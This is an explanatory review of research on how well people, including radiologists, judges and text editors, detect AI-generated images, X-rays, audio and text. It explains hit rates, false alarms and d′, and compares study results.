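# How Well People Detect AI-Generated Fakes Made to Match Their Source

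## What counts as a matched fake, and how detection is scored

AI-generated fakes are images, recordings, documents and texts that a generative AI system produced and that someone presents as something else, such as a news photograph, a patient's scan, a letter from a ministry or a page by a known novelist. Software catches some of them, and some carry a hidden watermark, but much of the checking is still done by people, such as editors, claims handlers and archivists, who must decide whether to accept an item. Researchers have run many experiments on how well people do this. In most, they mix genuine items with AI-made ones, show them to volunteers or professionals, and ask whether each item is genuine.

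The simplest way to make an AI-generated fake is to describe it. A user types that a man of 55 has an enlarged heart, and the system generates a chest X-ray to fit the description. Newer systems can also work from genuine material, such as a real X-ray, an agency's letterhead or an author's novels. Fakes made from such material keep much of what a reviewer would look at, so they deserve separate study.

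### Fakes, forgeries and matched fakes

A fake is an item whose claimed origin is false. For example, an AI-generated chest X-ray becomes a fake when someone puts it in a folder of patients' X-rays. A forgery is a fake that somebody makes or uses to deceive, such as the same X-ray attached to an insurance claim as the claimant's own scan. In most experiments, researchers mix the items themselves and record which are fake, so there is no forger. The results therefore measure how well people recognise fakes and apply only indirectly to forgery.

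A matched fake is a fake built from genuine material of the source it claims to come from. For example, someone might give a model a real patient's normal chest X-ray and ask it to add fluid around one lung. The ribs, collarbones and image grain come from the original X-ray, and the model invents only the fluid. A generic fake is built from a description alone, so the model has to invent the whole chest. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, made X-rays both ways. They use the term "image-conditioned generation" for the method that starts from a real image plus instructions.

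Fakes can match their source to different degrees. Wang and colleagues fed the models normal X-rays from their own hospital, but these came from different patients than the ones whose diseases the fakes depicted. The two groups were paired by sex and decade of age. Those fakes match an institution and its equipment. A fake made from a person's own scan would also match the individual, and Wang and colleagues warn that people could doctor their own scans to support false medical claims. The closest match comes from inpainting, in which a model replaces one object in a real photograph and leaves the rest alone. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025), in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, included such pictures in an online quiz. Most of the pixels in them were real, but they still count as fakes because each picture as a whole is presented as a record of a scene that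 was never photographed.

### Origin and truth

A reviewer may have to judge whether an item's stated origin is correct or whether its content is true. Evidence about provenance (where the item came from, who made it and who has handled it) answers only the question of origin.

Whether something is fake depends on its origin, so a fake can have accurate content. A hospital report that names the wrong lung is false but authentic if the radiologist who signed it wrote it and the hospital issued it. If a graduate loses her diploma and has an image model produce a new one with the right name, degree and date, the new diploma is fake even though every statement on it is true. The generated X-rays in Wang and colleagues' study are close to this second case. The researchers based their instructions to the models on the reports of real patients, including a 53-year-old man whose heart measured 0.65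 of the width of his chest. An image that followed those instructions faithfully would show a finding that a real man had, even though no X-ray machine took it. The study tested whether radiologists could tell the images' origin but did not check the images for diagnostic correctness, so it does not establish whether they followed the instructions.

A factual mistake is weak evidence that a document is fake, since genuine documents contain mistakes too. An implausible look is not much better evidence. In the quiz by Roca and colleagues, the image players misjudged most often was a genuine photograph of American troops in Afghanistan, from the United States national archives. The light looked odd, and a fast shutter had frozen a helicopter's rotor blades. Players judged it real in only 12.6% of answers.

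The experiments almost always score origin, and the measures below do the same.

### Hit rate, false alarm rate and balanced accuracy

A reviewer can mistake a fake for a genuine item or a genuine item for a fake, so measuring both errors takes two numbers. The hit rate, or sensitivity, is the share of fakes that reviewers call fake. The false alarm rate is the share of genuine items that they call fake, and specificity is one minus the false alarm rate.

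The four radiologists in the study by Wang and colleagues gave 5,120 answers on fakes and 1,280 on genuine X-rays. They called 2,306 of the fakes fake, a hit rate of 45.0%. They called 97 of the genuine ones fake, a false alarm rate of 7.6%, which makes the specificity 92.4%. Balanced accuracy is the average of hit rate and specificity:

(45.0% + 92.4%) ÷ 2 = 68.7%

Reviewers were 69% accurate on average, but 2,814 of their 5,120 answers on fakes (55%) were wrong. Their accuracy on the genuine X-rays raised the average. High accuracy on genuine X-rays doesn't show that a reviewer can detect fakes, because someone who answers "genuine" every time would get all the genuine ones right and miss every fake, for a balanced accuracy of 50%.

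The percentage of all answers that are correct is also a poor measure of detection. It was 54.5% here because four fifths of the images were fakes, and the radiologists did badly on those. A different mix of real and fake images would have changed the figure even if the radiologists were just as good at telling them apart.

### Discriminability and criterion

The standard remedy comes from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that separates how well people tell two things apart from which answer they favour when unsure. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain the reasoning and give the formulas in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*. Under this theory, each item, genuine or fake, arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Suspicion follows a bell curve for genuine items and another for fakes, which has a higher average but overlaps the first. The reviewer sets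 a threshold and answers "fake" to any item that arouses more suspicion than that.

Discriminability, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. The criterion is the position of the threshold, measured from the point midway between the peaks. Nobody can observe suspicion directly, but the hit rate and the false alarm rate are enough to work out both:

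d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

criterion = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage to a distance from the middle of a bell curve. It finds the point with that percentage of the area under the curve to its left, and measures the distance in standard deviations, the usual unit of a curve's spread. For example, z is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84%, and about −1 for 16%. The same change in percentage makes a bigger difference to z near the extremes. Going from 50% to 59% raises z by less than a quarter of a unit, while going from 90% to 99% raises it by more than a whole unit.

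For the radiologists, z(45.0%) is about −0.13 and z(7.6%) is about −1.43. Then

d′ = −0.13 − (−1.43) = 1.30

criterion = −½[−0.13 + (−1.43)] = 0.78

A d′ of zero is chance, so a d′ of about 1.3 means the radiologists could tell fake X-rays from genuine ones better than chance. Their criterion of about 0.8 is a strong lean towards "genuine", meaning they answered "fake" only when they were very suspicious. If they had had the same d′ but favoured neither answer, the model predicts that they would have caught about 74% of the fakes and wrongly rejected about 26% of the genuine X-rays. Whether that would be better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

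Judges can also lean towards calling images fake. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), which tested AI models as judges, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 96.2% of the AI-made portraits but recognised only 31.8% of the real photographs as real. Those rates again give a d′ of 1.3. The match is a coincidence, since the images were different, but the comparison is useful.

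| Reviewer | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Balanced accuracy | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, chest X-rays | 45.0% | 7.6% | 68.7% | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| The same d′ with no lean (calculated) | 74% | 26% | 74% | 1.3 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, portraits | 96.2% | 68.2% | 64.0% | 1.3 | −1.1 |

The radiologists mistook most of the fakes for genuine images, and the model labeled two in three genuine portraits as fake.

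A hit rate alone misleads in much the same way. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, people with an exceptional memory for faces caught 41% of synthetic faces, not far below the radiologists' 45%. But their average d′ was 0.02. They called real faces synthetic about as often as they did synthetic ones, so their "fake" verdict was almost no evidence that a face was synthetic. The ordinary participants had a d′ of nearly −0.5, meaning they called real faces synthetic more often than they did synthetic ones.

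Strong leans toward one answer are common but not universal. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) reports a test with short videos in which participants averaged 62% correct, with a d′ of 0.66 and an almost neutral criterion of 0.02. Their d′ was half that of the radiologists, although their accuracy was only seven percentage points lower (62% versus 69%).

This separation also helps in deciding what to do about a poor result, because instructions can change a lean toward one answer. Stanislaw and Todorov recall that in 1949 the president of the Radiological Society of North America remarked on how differently radiologists could classify the same X-ray. Differences in criterion were part of the cause. Radiologists were then told to go through all images with a low threshold and re-examine the positive ones with a high threshold.

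d′ is independent of the lean only if both curves are bell-shaped and equally wide, and yes-or-no answers alone are not enough to check this. Stanislaw and Todorov advise against pooling the answers of several people unless their skill and leanings are comparable. The 1.3 above pools four radiologists and two ways of making fakes, so it is a rough figure. Some authors leave the minus sign out of the formula for the criterion, which makes a lean towards "genuine" negative. Here a positive criterion means a lean towards "genuine".

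### How tests differ from life

A detection score depends on the test conditions as well as on the people tested. *As Good as a Coin Toss*, a survey of 1,276 people, lists several conditions that are common in experiments but rare outside them, such as unlimited time, instant feedback and being told in advance what percentage of the items are fake. Its own participants judged items in something like a social media feed, but they could not look up a source or read the comments.

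The most obvious difference is prevalence, the share of fakes. Fakes made up 80% of the X-rays in the study by Wang and colleagues and about two thirds of the images that players saw in the quiz by Roca and colleagues. Few reviewers see such high shares in ordinary work. Prevalence is not part of the formulas for hit rate and false alarm rate, but people who see many fakes may grow more suspicious, and Wang and colleagues concede that their mixture may have shifted the radiologists' thresholds. The radiologists, who did not know the share, still leaned heavily towards answering "genuine", which is more striking because most of the set was fake. Prevalence also determines how far one can trust a verdict of "fake", which the later section on decisions covers.

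They knew that they were looking for fakes. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes an experiment that began without that warning. Seventeen radiologists first rated the technical quality of X-rays, some of them made by ChatGPT, and then answered whether they had noticed anything unusual. Only 41% mentioned AI-generated images. Once they knew that the set contained fakes, they sorted fake from real with an average accuracy of 75%. The two percentages can't be compared directly, because the first counts radiologists and the second counts correct answers. Still, most of these radiologists did not raise the possibility of AI-generated images until someone told them, and people handling routine files get no such prompt.

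Tests also differ in whether they show items singly or in pairs. With a pair, the reviewer knows that exactly one item is fake and picks the more suspicious one. The reviewer doesn't have to set a threshold for calling an item fake, and a tendency to answer "genuine" can't let fakes through. Under Stanislaw and Todorov's formulas, a d′ of 1.3, which went with a balanced accuracy of 69% for the radiologists, should yield about 82% correct on pairs of one fake and one genuine item. The 13-point difference comes from the format, not from greater skill. A score on pairs is therefore a poor guide to how many fakes would get past a reviewer who sees one document at a time and has no guarantee that any of them is fake.

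Detection scores also depend on which fakes a study includes. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) generated more than 3,000 images for *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* and kept 450 that did not look AI-made at first glance. They then excluded from the analysis every image that participants had judged correctly more than 90% of the time, which removed 68 fakes but only 4 real photographs. Participants identified 76% of the remaining fakes, a figure that would have been higher with the easy ones included. Roca and colleagues instead mixed easy and hard fakes to represent what people are likely to come across. Wang and colleagues showed their radiologists every X-ray that the models had produced for the study, good or bad.

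An unselected set of fakes measures how well people detect a model's average output. A hand-picked set better represents the work of a forger, who needs only one convincing picture and can discard the failures. Kamali and colleagues selected their fakes this way and found that doing so had a marked effect on how accurately people could tell them from photographs. A hit rate from unselected fakes therefore probably overstates how well people would detect a patient forger's work.

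## How far untrained judgement can be relied on

Untrained people who judge an item only by looking, listening or reading are right a little more than half the time, which is slightly better than guessing. Their accuracy varies somewhat with the medium and much more with the AI system that made the fakes. In a few studies, people did reliably worse than guessing.

### Two reviews of the research

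*As good as chance*, a meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues, provides the broadest evidence on older fakes. It combines the results of 56 papers, found in a search up to October 2024, with 86,155 participants in all. Average accuracy was 55.5%.

| Medium | Results combined | Average accuracy | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 8 | 62.1% | 38.2–83.2% |
| Video | 26 | 57.3% | 47.8–66.6% |
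| Images | 18 | 53.2% | 42.1–64.6% |
| Text | 15 | 52.0% | 37.4–65.9% |
| All | 67 | 55.5% | 48.9–62.1% |

Every range includes 50%, so the data can't rule out guessing in any medium. Audio has the highest accuracy, but that figure comes from eight results and its range is so wide that the ranking means little. Diel and colleagues also estimate that people have a 39% chance of detecting a deepfake. Overall accuracy could still be above 50% if people did much better on genuine items. With help, such as feedback training or support from an AI tool, average accuracy rose to 65%.

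In *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, Ramos (2026) reviewed 30 studies published in 2025 and early 2026. Accuracy ranged from 28%, for 20 university instructors trying to pick out machine translations, to 100%, for two expert poetry critics. The studies differed too much for Ramos to calculate a pooled average. Of the studies' 34 accuracy figures, eight were above 50% by more than chance would explain. These were all three figures for voices, three of the seven for images and two of the 24 for text.

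The text result looks worse than it is because Ramos calculated the margin of error from the number of people in each study, regardless of how many items each person judged. By that method, a study with 20 reviewers needs an accuracy above 70% to count as beating chance, and about half of the text studies had 21 reviewers or fewer. Two people who assess applicants to a physical therapy course identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but by this method their result doesn't count as beating chance. Ramos also screened only the first 1,200 of 22,541 search results, though the last hundred screened contained nothing eligible.

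One small study in the review is relevant to everyday use. Its 21 participants had conversations with a partner who might be a person or a chatbot. Accuracy was 85% when the researchers had warned them about the chatbot and 52% without a warning.

### Images, sound and video

In the survey reported in *As Good as a Coin Toss*, participants averaged 51.2% accuracy, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They scored 49.4% on images, 50.7% on silent video, 53.7% on audio and 54.5% on video with sound. They recognised 64.6% of the genuine items and 38.8% of the synthetic ones. These rates give a d′ of about 0.1, so people could hardly tell the two kinds apart. The criterion was about 0.3, which reflects a tendency to answer "genuine" for both.

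Participants scored slightly higher on clips in a language they spoke (54.5%) than on clips in a foreign one (51.3%). Older people did worse than younger ones, especially on clips with sound. Synthetic video was harder to catch when the soundtrack was genuine (43.4%) than when it was also synthetic (49%).

People who took the quiz by Roca and colleagues did better, with 62% of their answers correct. About 12,500 people completed it in the first week of August 2024, giving some 287,000 answers. They identified 63% of the fakes, but the totals imply that they also called about 40% of the real photographs fake. They did best on pictures of people and worst on landscapes, whereas participants in the coin-toss study did worst on faces (46.6%) and best on landscapes (54.7%). The two studies used different pictures from different generators, so it would be rash to conclude that people can reliably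 judge any subject by eye.

Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, tested how well people detect fakes of the kind of photograph submitted in consumer disputes and insurance claims, such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. They collected 200 genuine photographs, had a language model describe each, and gave the descriptions to six image generators. The generators never saw the photographs, so these were generic fakes. The 136 participants, who had no forensic training, each judged ten genuine images and ten fakes, and were right 64.8% of the time. They caught 93% of the fakes from Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Plus but only 48.5% of those from Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image.

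People called 48.5% of the Google fakes fake, compared with 35.8% of genuine photographs, so they were somewhat more suspicious of the fakes. The two rates give a d′ of about 0.3, which is weak but above zero. Tan and colleagues describe the 48.5% as indistinguishable from chance because it is so close to 50%, but the false alarm rate is a better comparison.

In an earlier test, reported in *Seeing is not always believing* (2023), participants judged 44.2% of AI-generated images and 66.9% of real photographs to be real.

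| Study | Fakes called fake | Genuine items called fake | d′ (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Seeing is not always believing*, images | 55.8% | 33.1% | 0.6 |
| Roca and colleagues, images | 63% | about 40% | about 0.6 |
| *As Good as a Coin Toss*, all media | 38.8% | 35.4% | 0.1 |
| Tan and colleagues, images | 65.4% | 35.8% | 0.8 |

Each study used its own mix of strong and weak generators, and the weak ones raise the average, so the table is not evidence that people are keeping up with the technology.

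The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which people mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker in 80% of cases, a worse result than the reviews suggest. A voice clone is the audio equivalent of a matched fake because software builds it from recordings of the person. However, the figure does not measure how listeners judged genuine recordings.

### Text

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, readers judged whether news articles of about 200 words were written by a person or a model. Their accuracy fell as the models got larger, and was close to chance for GPT-3.

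Recent results are mostly a little better than that. In *TURING*, Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026) gave each of 214 people some of a set of 500 texts in ten genres. Language models had written half of the texts. Participants were right around 59% of the time and leaned slightly towards answering "human". They identified structured and factual formats more easily than complex genres. They could select reasons for their verdicts, such as monotony or lack of coherence, but this had very little effect on accuracy. Two detection programs reached 88% on the same texts. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), people who read justifications for moral and other choices identified the source consistently better than chance, but less than 75% of the time.

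Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) are more pessimistic in *Can Humans Tell?*. Their participants read news fragments on a website called JudgeGPT and rated them on two sliders, one from "machine" to "human" and the other from "fake" to "legitimate". Machine-written and human-written fragments got about the same average score on the first slider. This is weak evidence that people can't tell the difference, because about 98% of the fragments were machine-written, so fewer than 50 of the 2,318 judgements were of human-written ones. The paper's figures also conflict, because the 1,054 participants it reports, each judging at least five fragments, would have made more than 5,000 judgements.

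In two of the experiments in *Bot or not*, readers did no better than chance at telling AI fiction from human fiction. Sears and Weisberg, psychologists at Villanova University, took three published short stories and had ChatGPT write a counterpart to each. Participants read one human story and one AI story and said which was which. They were right 39.93% of the time in an experiment with 424 people and 51.97% in another with 481, according to *Nie odróżniali tekstów AI od tych napisanych przez ludzi*, a report by the Polish broadcaster TVN24. With samples of that size, guessing could easily produce 52%, but 40% is well below chance. A general tendency to answer "human" is unlikely to explain the low score, because readers knew that each pair contained one story of each kind.

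### A test that included judges and lawyers

Courts depend on the assumption that people can recognise a fake, or at least know when they can't. In the United States, judges screen disputed exhibits and juries decide whether the admitted ones are genuine. Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier tested that assumption in *The Authentication Illusion*, presented in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026). They asked 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and text passages as authentic or AI-generated.

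Overall, participants did slightly worse than chance, by a margin too large to be luck. They were at chance on images and audio and below it on video and text. They were too ready to accept synthetic images and audio as genuine and to dismiss genuine video and text as synthetic. Legal training made no difference.

With 1,783 participants, the result is reliable for the 28 items tested. It is weaker evidence that people score below chance on video or text in general, because each of the four media had only a few items, and two or three misleading ones could pull a medium's score below 50%. The finding about legal training is more reliable, since everyone faced the same kind of task.

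Wang, Cerrone and Sevier propose that once an opponent gives a specific reason to suspect AI, the party offering the evidence should have to show that it is more likely than not authentic. Courts would then routinely consider technical screening, the item's provenance and expert help.

### Why people can do worse than guessing

If half of the items are fake, a bias towards one answer can't push anyone below chance, since giving the same answer every time scores 50%. To score reliably less, people have to consistently apply a rule of thumb that tends to give the wrong answer.

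Suppose that reviewers call every polished photograph fake. If 60% of the genuine photographs in a set are polished and only 40% of the fakes are, the reviewers catch 40% of the fakes and reject 60% of the genuine pictures. Their accuracy is 40%. They have noticed a real difference between the two groups and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. (In an uneven set a lean can be enough. Always answering "genuine" scores 20% when four fifths of the items are fake.)

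Roca and colleagues suspect that the public has learned to associate a polished look with AI. Popular image generators tend to produce over-refined, studio-quality pictures, and quiz players found images from DALL-E 3 and Midjourney easier to identify. Players caught fewer than half of the fake faces made with generative adversarial networks, an older technique whose images look like amateur snapshots. Only three of the quiz's 1,000 or so images fooled more than 80% of players, and all were genuine photographs whose light and colour resembled AI art.

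People seem to judge whether a text is human by its quality. TVN24 quotes Weisberg as saying that people assume creative writing takes human qualities such as life experience and an understanding of emotions. In another of the Villanova experiments, more than 1,600 people each read and rated one story, and the AI stories got higher ratings for quality and for how absorbing they were. A reader who credits the better story to the human will therefore often be wrong. Weisberg explains the ratings by saying that the AI versions were clearer and usually stated their message outright. Ramos notes that people who assess personal statements and scientific manuscripts similarly often took AI-written documents for human work and thought them better.

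Rules of thumb also go out of date. Tan and colleagues point out that distorted lettering used to be a reliable sign of an AI image but is becoming less so. Their participants called 51.3% of genuine receipts fake, a higher share than in any other category. Perhaps they mistook faded or crumpled print for distorted AI lettering.

### Confidence and accuracy

People may feel just as sure of their judgement when the rule they follow is wrong. In the study by Wang, Cerrone and Sevier, participants were most confident about the medium they judged least accurately. Taking the test made them less confident, but the size of the drop had little to do with how well they had done.

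People are rarely corrected in daily life when they misjudge a fake. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) proposes that they remember the fakes they caught and don't notice the ones that fooled them. Self-assessed knowledge was also a poor guide to accuracy in *As Good as a Coin Toss*, where people who called themselves highly familiar with synthetic media scored 51.9% and those who called themselves unfamiliar scored 51.1%. Experience can help in some cases, mainly for frequent users of language models, whom the next section covers.

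In the study by Tan and colleagues, however, accuracy rose with confidence, from about 30% for answers given with a confidence of 2 out of 7 to 82% for those given with a 7. This may be partly because two of the six generators made fakes that almost everyone caught, so people could be both sure and right about those. Participants were still overconfident. Their average confidence was 5.2, which on Tan and colleagues' conversion means they expected to be right about 85% of the time, but they were right 65% of the time.

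Confidence may therefore help a reviewer decide which of their own verdicts on similar items to check first. But confidence is a poor reason to believe one reviewer over another, or to trust a verdict on video more than one on audio.

### Suspicion and genuine items

Warnings about AI fakes usually urge people to be more suspicious. If people become more suspicious without getting better at telling fakes from genuine items, their criterion shifts but d′ stays the same, so they catch more fakes but also reject more genuine items.

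According to the formulas, people who catch more fakes only by becoming more suspicious also reject many more genuine items. The participants in the study by Tan and colleagues caught 65% of the fakes and rejected 36% of the genuine photographs. At the same d′, catching 80% of the fakes would mean rejecting about 53% of the genuine photographs, and catching 90% would mean rejecting about 70%. At the d′ of the coin-toss survey, catching 80% of the fakes would mean rejecting about 77% of the genuine items.

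People apply different levels of suspicion to different material. Tan and colleagues' participants missed only 29.1% of the fake receipts, one of their three best results on fakes among the ten categories, but this was largely because they distrusted receipts in general and rejected about half of the genuine ones too. They were more trusting of photographs of damaged electronics, rejecting 31.2% of the genuine ones and missing 43.1% of the fakes. Their ability to tell fake from genuine was similar in both categories, with a d′ of about 0.5 for receipts and 0.7 for electronics. An insurer who looked only at missed fakes would conclude that people are good at judging receipts, and would overlook the honest customers whose receipts were refused.

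People can also grow more suspicious as they judge more items. Loth and colleagues found that accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 fragments, then declined after about 30 as people increasingly answered "fake". They attributed this to fatigue, but some participants may have noticed that nearly all of the fragments were machine-written.

In court, disbelief in genuine evidence can do as much harm as belief in a fake. William Matthewman, a federal magistrate judge in Florida, says in LaGrone's *AI-generated fake evidence is landing people in jail* that he worries about jurors who refuse to trust any audio or video, even if it is genuine. The dismissal of genuine video in the study by Wang, Cerrone and Sevier suggests that he has reason to worry.

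### What an average hides

A group's average may not describe any of its members. Loth and colleagues sorted their participants into "Skeptics", who gave low trust ratings regardless of the text's origin, and "Believers", who gave high ones. A panel with equal numbers of both could appear balanced overall, but whether an item was trusted would depend on who reviewed it. People also differ in ability, as one of the studies that Ramos reviewed found when it tested 250 people on faces. Some were consistently better than others at telling real faces from AI-generated ones.

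Whether people detect an AI-generated image often depends more on the model that made it than on who reviews it. Högemann, Betke and Thomas, in *What you see is not what you get anymore*, showed 104 people 25 real photographs and 25 AI-generated images of landscapes, buildings and interiors. Participants identified 63.7% of the AI images overall, but only 29% of those from FLUX.1-dev, one of the five models used. Somebody who wants to deceive an insurer can choose that model.

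A detection score should be reported with the date of the systems that made the fakes. The quiz by Roca and colleagues used image models from 2024 and earlier, and they expect that their 62% overstates how well people would do on newer images. Loth and colleagues used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other language models that companies have long since replaced. Weak generators raise scores even in newer studies. Tan and colleagues used six generators, and leaving out the two whose fakes were easiest to spot lowers the share of fakes that people caught from 65% to about 54%.

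## Choosing and training reviewers

An organisation that checks images or documents can look for two kinds of experience in a reviewer. One is knowledge of genuine material, which a radiologist gains from years of reading X-rays and a lecturer from years of marking essays. The other is familiarity with what AI systems tend to produce, such as the phrases that a language model overuses. People with one kind of experience may lack the other. A senior radiologist, for example, may never have seen an AI-generated X-ray.

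For text, knowledge of the generator seems to help far more. For images, neither kind of knowledge has made a large difference so far, though short training sessions have helped a little.

### Radiologists and other experts in the field

*The Rise of Deepfake Medical Imaging* (Tordjman et al., 2026) is the full account of the experiment in which most unwarned radiologists did not mention AI. The experiment tested knowledge of genuine medical images among 17 radiologists at 12 centres in six countries. Some were still in training, and others had up to 40 years of experience.

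The first set contained 154 X-rays of chests, spines and limbs, half from patients and half from GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Without knowing the study's purpose, the radiologists rated the images' technical quality, gave diagnoses and said whether they had noticed anything unusual. Seven of the 17 reported AI-generated images. The researchers then explained the purpose and asked the radiologists to sort the images into real and AI-generated. Their average accuracy was 75%. Finally, the radiologists sorted 110 new chest X-rays, half of them from RoentGen, a model that Stanford researchers developed to generate such images. Accuracy was 70%, and the difference between the two sets could be due to chance.

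An accuracy of 75% implies a d′ of at least about 1.3, similar to that of the four radiologists in the earlier study by Wang, Wang and colleagues. Radiologists can therefore tell these fakes from real X-rays better than chance, but they misjudge about one image in four when they know what to look for.

The 41% is the share of radiologists who noticed synthetic images without prompting (seven of 17), not the share of synthetic images they identified, so the first phase gives no hit rate for unwarned radiologists. With only 17 radiologists, the share of all radiologists who would notice could be anywhere from about 22% to 64%, by the usual margin of error. Some accounts misreport the 41%. Chingarande (2026), in *The Other Side of the Stethoscope*, writes that the radiologists identified 41% of synthetic images without prompting, and that all 264 images were synthetic and came from "generative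 adversarial methods". Half of the images were real, and the fakes came from GPT-4o and a diffusion model.

According to RSNA, accuracy did not correlate with years in practice, although individual scores on the ChatGPT images ranged from 58% to 92%. JUCM, a journal of urgent care medicine, reports that previous familiarity with AI also made no difference.

One possible reason is that radiologists spend their careers diagnosing X-rays, which they can do without asking whether the images are real. They diagnosed the fake and real X-rays equally well, with an accuracy of about 92%, according to JUCM. Practice improves a skill mainly when people learn of their mistakes, and hospitals have had little reason to tell radiologists which images were synthetic.

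Musculoskeletal radiologists were significantly more accurate than the other radiologists. This may be because they read fractures every day and many of the faults were in the bones. Tordjman describes bones that are too smooth, spines that are unnaturally straight, and clean fractures that often affect only one side of the bone. However, a group of 17 can have included only a few radiologists from each specialty, so employers shouldn't rely on this result without a larger test.

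Other relevant professions have not shown a consistent advantage. Legal training made no difference in the study by Wang, Cerrone and Sevier. Ramos's review includes two admissions assessors and two poetry critics who were almost always right, but also university instructors who did badly.

Intelligence analysts also did no better than the public before training. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) tested 32 US government analysts. Their accuracy before training was about 72%, while members of the public had scored around 75% on the larger collection from which the researchers took the pictures. Analysts with no digital forensics experience scored 62.7%, and those with some scored about 74%. Forensic experience may therefore matter more than job title, although each of these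 subgroups had only about ten members.

### What a warning changes

Blum (2026), in *AI-generated X-rays stump radiologists*, reports that 76% of the radiologists had not known that tools like ChatGPT could produce realistic X-rays. Reviewers have little reason to look for a kind of fake they have never heard of, so telling them what generators can now make is the easiest way to give them some knowledge of the generator.

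The radiology study can't show how much the warning improved detection, because its figures from before and after the warning measure different things. The small chatbot study in Ramos's review did use the same measure throughout, and it found far higher accuracy with a warning than without. A warning can make people use what they already know about how a chatbot writes, though it can't teach them anything new about it.

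A general warning to be suspicious can make reviewers distrust genuine items. Blum notes that the radiologists were equally confident about real and fake X-rays, so no one could have used their confidence to tell which answers were false alarms. A specific warning, such as one that lists which generators can make this kind of image and what mistakes they make, should therefore be more useful than a general one.

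### People who edit AI text

Some people are very good at recognising AI-written text. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid freelancers to judge 300 articles in five batches of 60. Half of each batch came from American publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. A language model wrote the other half, using the genuine articles' titles, subtitles and approximate lengths. The freelancers, who did not see the titles, gave a verdict on each article, rated their confidence and wrote a paragraph of reasons, which limited them to about 8 to 12 articles an hour. The researchers gave them no training and never told them which answers were wrong.

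In the first batch, four readers who did not use language models for writing caught 56.7% of the AI articles but also labeled about 52% of the genuine ones AI-written, for a d′ of about 0.1, which is close to chance. Five readers who often used language models to write or edit caught 92.7% and mislabeled only 3.3% of the genuine articles, for a d′ of about 3.3. Their confidence was only slightly higher, at 4.4 out of 5 compared with 4.0, so confidence would be a poor basis for choosing reviewers.

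The successful readers had spent a lot of time reading AI text closely, often to correct it. Neither a writing job nor daily use of a chatbot was enough. Of the four unsuccessful readers, three worked with words, one as a writer, one as a copywriter and English tutor, and one in transcription and editing. The fourth used chatbots daily but worked in finance and did not use them for writing.

Only those five went on to the other batches. Their average scores, calculated here from their individual results, were as follows.

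| Author of the AI articles | Average hit rate | Average false alarm rate | Majority vote: errors in 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 3.3% | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 10.0% | 0 |
| GPT-4o, then paraphrased | 94.7% | 4.0% | 0 |
| o1-pro | 79.3% | 3.3% | 1 |
| o1-pro, with instructions to sound human | 74.0% | 7.3% | 0 |

The majority vote of the five was wrong about one of 300 articles. (The later section on decisions covers why a vote can be more accurate than its members.) For the last and most difficult batch, Russell and colleagues paid the readers to list the signs they looked for, turned the lists into a guidebook, and had o1-pro, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, write articles that avoided those signs. They also gave it genuine articles from the same publication as examples, so these were matched fakes. The vote was still right about every article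 in this batch, but the readers were less confident.

### How far the result generalises

The study's title suggests that frequent users in general are good detectors, but Russell and colleagues selected theirs carefully. One of the five people in a pilot, who edited AI text every day, did almost perfectly. The researchers then recruited ten more people who had edited AI text and had a professional background in writing or editing. Five of them failed a short test of five difficult articles, and another fell short of the 90% pass mark on the full batch of 60, so only four of the ten got through. Their experience alone did not guarantee success, although some of those who failed the short test might have done well on ordinary articles.

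The 92.7% comes from the same 60 articles that the researchers used to select the readers. Anyone who scored badly on them was excluded, so the average was bound to be high. The other 240 articles are a fairer test. On those, the five readers caught about 86% of the fakes and wrongly rejected about 6% of the genuine articles. That is a d′ of about 2.6, still twice that of the radiologists with X-rays.

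One reader, Annotator 3, accounted for most of the drop. Annotator 3 caught every Claude article and 93.3% of the paraphrased ones, but only 16.7% of those by o1-pro and none of the final batch. This reader treated informal writing, such as contractions, slang and the words "just" and "actually", as a sign of a human author, and so misjudged nearly every article once o1-pro began to write that way. The reader still recognised almost all the genuine articles, so an employer who checked only for false accusations would have missed the decline.

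Another reader, Annotator 2, had never used Claude and did worse on its articles, catching 80% of them and wrongly rejecting 30% of the genuine articles in that batch. But three others who had never used Claude caught at least 96.7%. So knowledge of one model can carry over to another if a reader doesn't rely too much on words that one model uses often.

Five readers of American non-fiction, with models from 2024, are a narrow basis for a general rule. In a larger study, *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025), 19 native speakers judged nearly 9,000 examples in nine languages, with an average accuracy of 87.6%. All 19 were students or researchers with expertise in language technology.

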